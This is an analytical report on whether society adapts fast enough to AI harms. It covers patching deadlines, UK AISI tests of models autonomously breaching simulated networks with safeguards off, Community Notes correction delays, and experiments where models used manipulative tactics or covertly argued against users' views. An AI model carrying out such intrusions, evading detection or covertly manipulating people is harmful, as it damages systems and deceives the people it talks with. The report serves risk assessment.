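CISA can order US federal civilian agencies to patch. An earlier order required them to fix flaws in the KEV catalogue by set dates and report their progress, but it didn't penalise agencies that missed the dates, according to SecurityWeek. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new order, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest.

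The directive uses four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it gives them full control. If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it. It must also carry out what CyberScoop describes as a forensic triage, a check for signs that somebody has already broken in. The check makes sense when the time to exploit is negative, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

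CISA gave AI as one of its reasons, pointing to the growing number of flaws that AI helps people find and the shrinking time for repairs (Inside Privacy). Agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*), which means until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers. There are therefore no results from the new deadlines yet.

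Verizon's figures are weak evidence of whether the old deadlines worked, because few of the 13,000 organisations can be federal civilian agencies, and for the others CISA's list is only advice. Advice alone hasn't been enough, since organisations left about three quarters of the listed flaws at least partly open. A fair test of the deadlines would compare how agencies and similar organisations outside the government handled the same flaws before and after CISA listed them.

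Thailand's outbreak records give some reason to expect more from the new directive. Diseases that by law had to be reported within three hours had very quick notification and response. The directive's three-day limit also covers a short list of emergencies, so an agency can concentrate its staff on them. However, a health worker can report a disease with a phone call, whereas patching a server may interrupt a service that people depend on. An agency that meets the deadline on the machines it knows about may still leave forgotten ones unpatched.

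### What AI has changed for attackers

AI models can now carry out long attacks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) gives the details for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

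| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold out for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

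These times are lower limits on what a real attack would take, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On tasks that involved evading detection, the model scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden, so an organisation that watches its network closely may still catch them.

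Outside the laboratory, AI-assisted attacks increased later than many officials expected. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

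These attacks all used known weaknesses. Attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which let them try old weaknesses on more targets at lower cost. A forgotten server may have been safe for years because no criminal thought it worth an afternoon's work, but it may become worth attacking when the work costs only a few dollars.

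### Early access for defenders

AI can look for software flaws as well for the software's owner as for an attacker. Some developers have therefore given their strongest cyber models to defenders first. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview under tight restrictions. OpenAI first offered a cyber version of GPT-5.4 to vetted experts, then set up a broader programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes the programme as more open than Anthropic's approach but still carefully controlled.

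OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes how defenders get access to its models. Most use GPT-5.5, a general model, with fewer restrictions on security work once OpenAI has approved them. A smaller group of verified defenders gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is more capable at security work and refuses fewer requests, under stricter checks and monitoring. Security companies can also build the models into their products without giving customers direct access. OpenAI later committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

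The benefit of early access depends on what defenders can finish before attackers get a similar model. Suppose they have a lead of six months and software companies need one of those months to write the patches. That leaves 150 days for installation, after which 9% of machines are still exposed on the hopeful curve above and 76% on the gloomy one. With a lead of three months, the figures are 38% and 84%. If most machines eventually get their patches, a longer lead is extremely valuable. If most never do, even six months achieves little. (In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed.)

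A developer can't set the length of the lead alone, because a rival may release a similar model or a thief may steal the weights. But it can decide who gets access, and the discouraging curve suggests giving priority to companies whose software updates itself. One engineer at such a company can protect millions of machines, rather than just the machines of a single firm.

### Whether finding flaws faster helps

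AI has already changed which part of the patch cycle is slowest. OpenAI says the bottleneck used to be finding flaws and is now patching them. Its Codex Security tool, which searches code for flaws and proposes repairs, scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks counted more than 500,000 as fixed. These figures count fixes to source code. When customers run software on their own machines, a fix does not protect them until they install the new version.

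Volunteers maintain much of the world's basic software, and they have little time for extra reports of flaws. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Many AI-generated reports are also false alarms, but somebody still has to read them before rejecting them. OpenAI therefore pays security researchers to check the reports and proposed patches before they reach the maintainers. In a first five-day sprint, the researchers found hundreds of issues to review, but the projects merged only dozens of patches, with more under way.

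A similar queue can form at the customer's end. A security team that can install 100 patches a month keeps up if 90 arrive. If AI raises that number to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 600 after a year. Attackers can use each of those patches to locate the flaw it fixes, so quicker discovery could leave the team worse off than before, at least for a while.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because one update can fix many flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. An update with 300 repairs takes about as much effort to install as one with ten, so people who install it promptly benefit from the extra discoveries with almost no extra effort. Users of online services benefit without doing anything, because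 the provider patches its own servers.

Old flaws may also become scarcer. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, received more than a thousand security patches in one month of autumn 2026. Many of the flaws they fixed had presumably been exploitable for years. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers write new ones, the number of patches should eventually fall and software should become safer.

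Finding flaws faster therefore clearly helps software that updates itself, but its benefit for everything else is doubtful. People with equipment that nobody maintains are the least likely to benefit. Other measures, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet or replacing it, are more useful to them.

### Google's case against costlier security

Google recommends only 2+ security for the weights of a cyber-capable model because it expects that, with automated defence and social adaptation, the benefits of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. The patching record is a reasonable test of both expectations.

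Automated defence is the more promising of the two. AI can already find flaws and write repairs in large numbers, but using it to act on a working system is harder. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can automate more easily because they know at once whether an attack has worked, while defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each such action and take responsibility for it, and that organisations can't rely on automated defence yet.

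The British government is trying to change this. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, and the government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts, and judging further steps partly by how easy they are to reverse. That is good advice for a bank or a hospital, but it means defenders will adopt automation more slowly than attackers.

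Social adaptation has a worse record so far. CISA's catalogue of flaws is public, yet organisations closed a smaller share of them in the latest report than in the one before. Those data end before AI greatly sped up the discovery of flaws, so they can't show how organisations will respond to that change. They do show that most organisations don't act within a month, even when there is a public warning, an available patch and confirmed attacks. Patching also can't stop every attack. When AI models reached outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

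The best evidence for Google's position is that there was no wave of attacks for several months after capable cyber models appeared. But developers kept the strongest models behind safeguards or restricted access during those months, and these protections, whose value is in question, may partly explain why no wave came. A thief could remove the safeguards from stolen weights. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off and cautions that its results therefore don't reflect public use, but this also makes them a better guide to the capabilities a thief would have.

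If an attacker steals a model's weights in the first week, defenders also lose their head start, the months they needed to install patches. Strong security is therefore most valuable while a model is clearly ahead of anything the public can use. Automated defence can't replace it during that period, because defenders need the weights to stay secure while they install the patches.

Google's framework partly allows for this by letting the company accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better, or if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new 2+ standard but notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

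A rule based on the patching evidence would start at a higher security level and relax over time. Google could protect a new cyber model against state-backed thieves while no public model matched it, then drop to level 2+ once similar models were freely available or the patches it made possible had reached most machines. The rule would then hold back innovation for months rather than for the life of the model. Companies such as Qualys already collect the data needed to track how far the patches had spread.

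## False information online: speed of spread and speed of correction

A correction on a social media platform reaches everyone who opens the post as soon as the platform displays it, unlike a software patch. Most of the delay comes from noticing the false claim and agreeing on what is wrong with it. Platforms record these steps to the minute, so fact-checking is probably the easiest to time of the "social defenses" Google relies on against manipulation.

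### How fast false stories spread

The best-known measurements come from Twitter, now X. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced how stories investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread there between 2006 and 2017. It covered about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at the same rate, so the difference came from human users.

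The sample contains only stories that fact-checkers chose to investigate, so it leaves out routine true reports such as football results. The study therefore compares true rumours with false ones and doesn't show that false stories spread faster than ordinary news. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* compares misleading articles with mainstream news, and finds that the misleading articles pass through longer chains of users but reach a smaller total audience.

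Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the 2018 data in 2021 and found that true and false cascades of the same size have much the same structure, according to the summary by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. False stories seem to spread in the same way as true ones, only further. They also last longer. In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, the average false cascade lasted about 150 hours and the average true one about 72, which leaves a correction more time to have some effect.

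Most posts get their audience very early, though. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet got half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. Misleading posts that later receive a correction spread for longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found that these posts take an average of 6.25 hours to get half of their reposts from the first 36 hours. In another dataset, used in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), the median post took about three days to reach 95% of its views.

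### How long a correction takes

Estimates of how long professional fact-checkers take to check a story differ widely. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, cite earlier research that puts the average delay at up to four days. *Specious Sites* (2023), which tracks stories across unreliable news websites, finds that they circulated for one to two months on average before PolitiFact, Reuters or AP News checked them. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring the delay from different starting points, since a story may be on obscure websites for weeks before anyone thinks it worth checking. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check, and Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says their most important criterion is a claim's potential to cause harm.

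X relies on volunteers instead. In its Community Notes programme, contributors write short notes on posts they think are misleading and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. For notes written between January 2023 and May 2025, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 15.3 hours from the post to its first helpful note. Chuai and colleagues, whose English-language data end in June 2024, found a median of 18.1 hours. The averages were far longer, at 65.7 and 62.9 hours, because some notes appeared many days after the post.

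It takes longer for someone to write a note than for raters to judge it. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 hours until the raters reach a verdict.

An earlier version of Chuai's study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), found that X had displayed only 10.1% of notes. Many of the rest had too few ratings, while others had support from only one political side. Some deserved to fail, and a post often attracts several notes, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten misleading posts go uncorrected. But *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate and well-sourced notes about politically charged events frequently went unpublished.

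X withdraws a displayed note if later ratings turn against it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes about health and politics were more likely than others to disappear. The rule that makes notes credible to both sides therefore works most slowly and least reliably on some of the subjects a manipulation campaign would be likely to choose.

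### What a note can still prevent

Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that a note reduced later reposts by 61.2%. But over the first 36 hours after posting, the reduction was only 14.9%, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

Slaughter and colleagues reached similar results by another method. They followed 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023, 6,757 of which received notes, and compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had been spreading in the same way.

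| | Reduction after the note | Reduction over the post's life | Share that came before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% | 75% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% | 59% |

The last column follows from the other two. If a 13.5% cut in later views amounts to 5.5% of all views, later views must have been about 41% of the total. Notes reduce viewing much less than sharing, and Chuai and colleagues point out that X's recommendation algorithm doesn't demote a post for having a note. Many people therefore still see the false claim, but with the correction underneath.

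A worked example shows how much depends on the delay. Pfeffer and colleagues found that the number of new views falls roughly in proportion to a tweet's age, which gives a logarithmic curve for the total. With a constant chosen here to match their half-life of 79.5 minutes, the curve is:

share of first-day views after t minutes = ln(1 + t/5) / ln(289)

Suppose an ordinary post gets 100,000 views on its first day and a note appears after 18.1 hours. By then, 95% of the views have happened. If the note cuts the remaining 5,000 by 13.5%, it prevents about 700 views, or 0.7% of the total.

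That is too pessimistic for the posts that matter most, since posts that attract notes tend to keep spreading. If their reposts decline with a half-life of 6.25 hours, the share still to come after t hours is 2^(−t/6.25). The last column of this table is that share multiplied by Chuai's 61.2%.

| Delay before the note appears | Ordinary post: first-day views still to come | Post that gets a note: reposts still to come | Reposts the note prevents |
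|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 43% | 80% | 49% |
| 9 hours | 17% | 37% | 23% |
| 15.3 hours | 8% | 18% | 11% |
| 18.1 hours | 5% | 13% | 8% |

The rough curve is fairly close to the estimates by Chuai and colleagues. It gives a reduction of 8% at the median delay, compared with their estimated median of 10.1%. If all notes appear at two hours, it gives 49%, compared with 52.3% in their simulation. The real average reduction is higher than the table suggests because early notes prevent many reposts. In Slaughter's data, the fastest quarter of notes, which arrived within 12 hours, cut a post's total reposts by 24.9%, while the slowest quarter, which took more than 47 hours, cut them by 0.1%.

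An individual false claim therefore does its harm quickly relative to this system, which usually responds after nearly three half-lives. When a campaign repeats the same claim for two years, each post may still escape timely correction, but the notes on earlier posts may slowly make the claim less credible if people see them.

### AI-written and reused notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, although human contributors still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker ran one such system for three months (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). It wrote 1,614 notes, and politically moderate raters scored them about ten percentage points higher than human notes. But X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first about two thirds of the time. As a result, the AI notes received fewer ratings,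 and X displayed 13% of them, compared with 18% of human notes.

Across all writers, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes from September 2025 to March 2026, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was almost the same, at 6.0 hours for AI and 6.3 for humans, because an AI writer can't speed up the people who rate its notes.

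In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe their own system, an AI writer built by the Community Notes team. By June 2026, it was producing 52% of all displayed notes. They report that the number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced. When the system and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the system's note came first 60% of the time.

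The delay figures from 2022 to 2025 are therefore probably too long for X today. The median post is 185 minutes old when it enters the largest stream open to AI writers. If a writer responded at once and the raters took another six hours, the note would appear about nine hours after the post. On the curve above, 37% of reposts would still be to come, nearly three times as many as at 18.1 hours. To publish notes much sooner, X would have to speed up the rating, which depends on volunteers.

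One way to reduce this delay is to reuse notes that people have already approved. X does this when the same image or video appears in another post. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) tested the idea on written claims by checking whether claims with notes on X had been repeated on Bluesky, a rival platform. Of 340 claims, 140 appeared there, in 916 posts. For 48% of those posts, the note already existed when the post appeared, so it could have been attached immediately. However, more than a quarter of the automatic system's matches were wrong. Reusing notes also helps only with repeated claims, so it would do little against a campaign that used AI to invent a new story for each audience.

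*Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024) gives another reason why broader coverage may matter. In its theoretical model, a platform that checks only a small share of stories can do worse than one that checks none, because users start to trust whatever has no flag.

### Adaptation over years

Defences against false claims online have improved in some ways. In the early version of Chuai's study, notes cut later reposts by about 25% in the programme's first month and by about 70% after 21 months. TikTok, YouTube and Meta have since introduced similar systems.

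Meta, however, ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States when it adopted community notes. These notes are not a full replacement, because they draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of notes refer to a fact-checking source, and the R Street Institute found that AI note writers rely heavily on Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and AP News. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) treats this reliance as an important caveat to the quality of notes. Full Fact adds that X has no framework for prioritising the most harmful claims. Platforms may be getting faster at distributing fact-checks while weakening the organisations that produce them.

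The programme's growth has also brought more disagreement among contributors. In its early years, they agreed about most posts that received several notes. After X opened it worldwide in 2023, they came to disagree about 69% of such posts.

People still cannot reliably identify synthetic media by eye or ear. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The fakes in those experiments came from older systems than today's, so unaided accuracy is unlikely to have improved much. Shared checks look more promising. When Arora and colleagues filtered a week of English-language notes, 398 of the 864 they examined at that stage depended on an image or video, often because of a claim that AI had made it. Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest reductions in sharing where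 a note warned of altered media. However, Li and Bakker's AI system for writing notes had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content.

Provenance labels are meant to show viewers where an image or other file came from. Under the main standard, C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC helped to found, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of the file's origin and edits. The record reaches viewers only if every program and platform that handles the file preserves it. When OpenAI began adding these records to its images in 2024, it warned that most social media platforms removed them on upload and that taking a screenshot would also remove them. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether an image is authentic, and someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that adds no label. The share of images that still carry a readable label when people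 see them would measure adoption better than the number of companies that have joined the standard.

Media-literacy teaching can help, but perhaps not everywhere or for long. Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, showed people short tips for spotting false stories. Americans became about 27% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. In India, an educated online group improved at first but lost the gain, and a largely rural sample did not improve. The study tested a single lesson, and years of schooling could work better.

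Some parts of the system have clearly improved, while others have stayed the same or got worse. These measurements don't give a halving time for the harm per exposure, which a developer would need before saying that society is adapting fast enough.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Several researchers think the problem of false news is smaller than the public believes, mainly because few people see much of it. Grinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* also supports this view. Of the tweets that linked to news, 25% linked to fake or extremely biased outlets, but the share fell to 12% after an adjustment for differences in how active users were.

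Fake stories were even rarer in France. In 60 million political tweets from around the 2017 presidential election, *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* counted 4,888 shares of links to stories that the newspaper *Le Monde* had listed as fake, or about one for every 12,000 tweets. The list may have missed many fake stories.

The effect of AI on the 2024 elections also seems to have been smaller than feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) that the makers of half the deepfakes did not intend to deceive anyone, and that much of the deceptive material would have been cheap to produce without AI.

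This evidence gives good reason to doubt that false posts routinely sway whole electorates. It supports an argument about severity more than one about speed, since it suggests that the maximum harm is low, not that society catches the harm in time. Concentration is also less reassuring for violence than for voting, because a few hundred people who believe the same rumour can form a mob, while an election depends on millions. The 2024 cases provide little evidence about persuasion in conversation, where a model answers one person's objections as they arise, or about the much more capable models that came later.

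### What platform data leave out

Even on public platforms, researchers can measure sharing much more accurately than viewing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) has to estimate how many posts each user viewed based on how many that user reposted the month before, because its data don't record views directly. No one can count the misleading posts that never attracted a note, either. Slaughter and colleagues had no way to estimate that number, and an accurate figure for the response lag would have to account for it.

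Belief and behaviour are harder to measure than reposts. A drop in reposts may mean that fewer people believe a claim, or that people have become embarrassed to share it in public. Experiments can measure changes in belief, but a repost count can't show whether someone stayed at home on polling day or refused a vaccine.

Private messages and chatbot conversations don't appear in these records. A false claim in an encrypted group has no public post for a volunteer to attach a note to, and the platform can't read it. Only the company that runs a hosted chatbot can see its conversations, and when an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, there may be nobody who can record when a false claim first appeared.

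## Experiments on AI persuasion: how fast beliefs change and how long the change lasts

Researchers measure how far AI can change beliefs by asking people for their opinion, having some of them talk with a persuasive AI model, and then asking again. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moves the average opinion by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that change fades within months. The danger to a society also depends on how quickly a persuader can get many people into such conversations, which may take far longer than changing one person's mind.

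### Change within one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

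The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so restricting only the largest models would leave persuasive ones available.

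The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence, but it made the models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by the more persuasive GPT-4o version were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to fabricate information made it no more convincing, so lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people. Perhaps a model that has to make many claims runs out of accurate ones. The most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinion by an estimated 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

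Newer models persuade better than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader. The AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, while elite competitive debaters moved them 8 points more and professional canvassers 7. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000.

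The AI's advantage came largely from its writing speed. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. A developer could impose similar limits on a hosted model, but this would annoy its other users and still leave it as persuasive as a champion debater.

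Voting intentions are harder to shift than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that supported one of the two main candidates, and the researchers compared them with participants whose AI supported the other. In the US, the share intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share for Donald Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The gain for Poilievre was only 2.5 points when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence.

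*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both sets of experiments, puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. It also notes that the AI moved opinion by more than ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Voters had probably thought less about that measure than about Trump. If so, a campaign would gain most from using AI on obscure issues, which journalists and opponents also watch less closely.

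### Manipulation and action

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation more directly, in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who made choices about public policy, investments or dietary supplements. Some talked with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others talked with the same model when it was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so the study measures the effect of an AI conversation relative to one-sided reading, not the conversation's total effect.

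On public policy, people in both AI groups changed their beliefs more often than the card readers did, and more of them agreed to sign a petition. Results were about the same in the two AI groups, even though the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies in one group and 9% in the other. Counting such tactics in a model's output is therefore a poor way to predict how much the model will influence people. The AI was least effective on health, and results in India mostly differed from those in the other two countries, so a developer can't safely generalise from one topic or country.

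King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes how Google uses these tests alongside its critical level for manipulation, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Participants gave their final answers and were debriefed in the same session. The results don't measure how long the change lasts or how a campaign grows, so they don't directly support the "lower velocity" that Google's framework attributes to this harm.

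Opinion change also doesn't reliably predict action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After conversations averaging seven minutes, people were 13 percentage points more likely to sign than the comparison group in one experiment and 20 points more likely in another. The methods that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so an evaluation that measures only opinion change could miss a model that is good at getting existing supporters to act.

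Signing a petition is a small act, and these results may not extend to violence or refusing a vaccine. But unlike an opinion, an action stays done even if the person loses interest a week later.

### How long the change lasts

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of the original effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, policy opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidate preference | About 1 month | About a third |
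| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, policy opinions, AI | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| The same, charity donations after talking with AI | About 4½ months | None detectable |

The one-third figure for candidate preference is less certain than it appears, because it is based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their opinion a month later. When Lin and colleagues compared the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly, about a quarter of the original difference remained, and they couldn't distinguish that remaining difference from zero with the smaller follow-up sample.

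Before 2026, the longest follow-up in an experiment on AI persuasion was two months, in a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted through the follow-up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that the changes persisted after about two weeks, but this is based on only 47 people.

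The newer follow-up suggests that the change fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. If opinions lost about 60% of the change every month, less than 0.02% would remain after ten months. In fact, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, which is small but far from nothing. (The one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and issues, so they give only a rough curve.)

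This fading partly supports the slow-harm assumption. Mowshowitz worried that persuaded people won't want the persuasion reversed, but after a single conversation most of the change disappears on its own. The worry is stronger if people talk with the same AI every week, because repeated conversations might renew the effect or build on it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

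### Reach across a population

The average shift in a population is the effect per conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points but only 1% of voters take part, average opinion moves by 0.1 points.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform for four weeks before any persuasion began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation on the subject moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had few chances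 to argue because people rarely raised anything relevant.

On these figures, getting about 9% of users to have one open conversation could have the same total effect as eight weeks of covert persuasion of every user. A company that wanted to influence its own users would therefore face a tradeoff, because open persuasion is more effective but easier for regulators and journalists to notice.

AI removes the limit that labour placed on how many people a persuader can reach. A million conversations of 14 minutes each would take human canvassers about 233,000 hours, or more than 100 working years. A model can hold them all at once if a million people turn up. The limit is now people's attention, which the experiments don't test because they pay participants to take part. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia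 (2025), and they chose to talk with it anyway.

Persuasion that changes individuals' beliefs quickly can therefore still take a long time to harm society. Suppose a campaign reaches 0.1% of voters in its first month and its total reach doubles every month. It would then need more than six months to reach 10%, and by that time most of the effect on the first people it persuaded would have faded. A company that already has hundreds of millions of users could reach people much faster, but only if it could steer their conversations towards politics without driving them away.

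### Votes in a close election

Imagine an election with 5 million voters, in which the leading candidate is 25,000 votes ahead. A campaign for the runner-up has to switch just over 12,500 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The number of votes it switches is:

votes switched = voters × share reached × change in vote choice × share of the change left on polling day

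The low estimate below uses the 1.4-point gain for Trump, and the high one uses the 7.2-point gain for Poilievre. A conversation a month before the vote keeps a third of its effect, and one on the last day keeps all of it. The shares of voters reached, 1% and 10%, are assumptions, since none of these experiments measures how many voters a real campaign could get to talk to an AI. The last column avoids this assumption by giving the share a campaign would have to reach to overturn the result.

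| Estimate | Timing | Share reached | Votes switched | Share it would need to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A month before | 1% | 230 | 54% |
| Low | Last day | 1% | 700 | 18% |
| High | A month before | 10% | 12,000 | 10% |
| High | Last day | 10% | 36,000 | 3.5% |

The lowest estimate is less than a fiftieth of the votes needed to overturn the result, and the highest is almost three times the number needed. Because the range is so wide, nobody can infer the danger to an election from the effect of one conversation. Timing alone changes the estimate threefold, so a campaign that waits until the last days gains votes and also leaves little time for a response.

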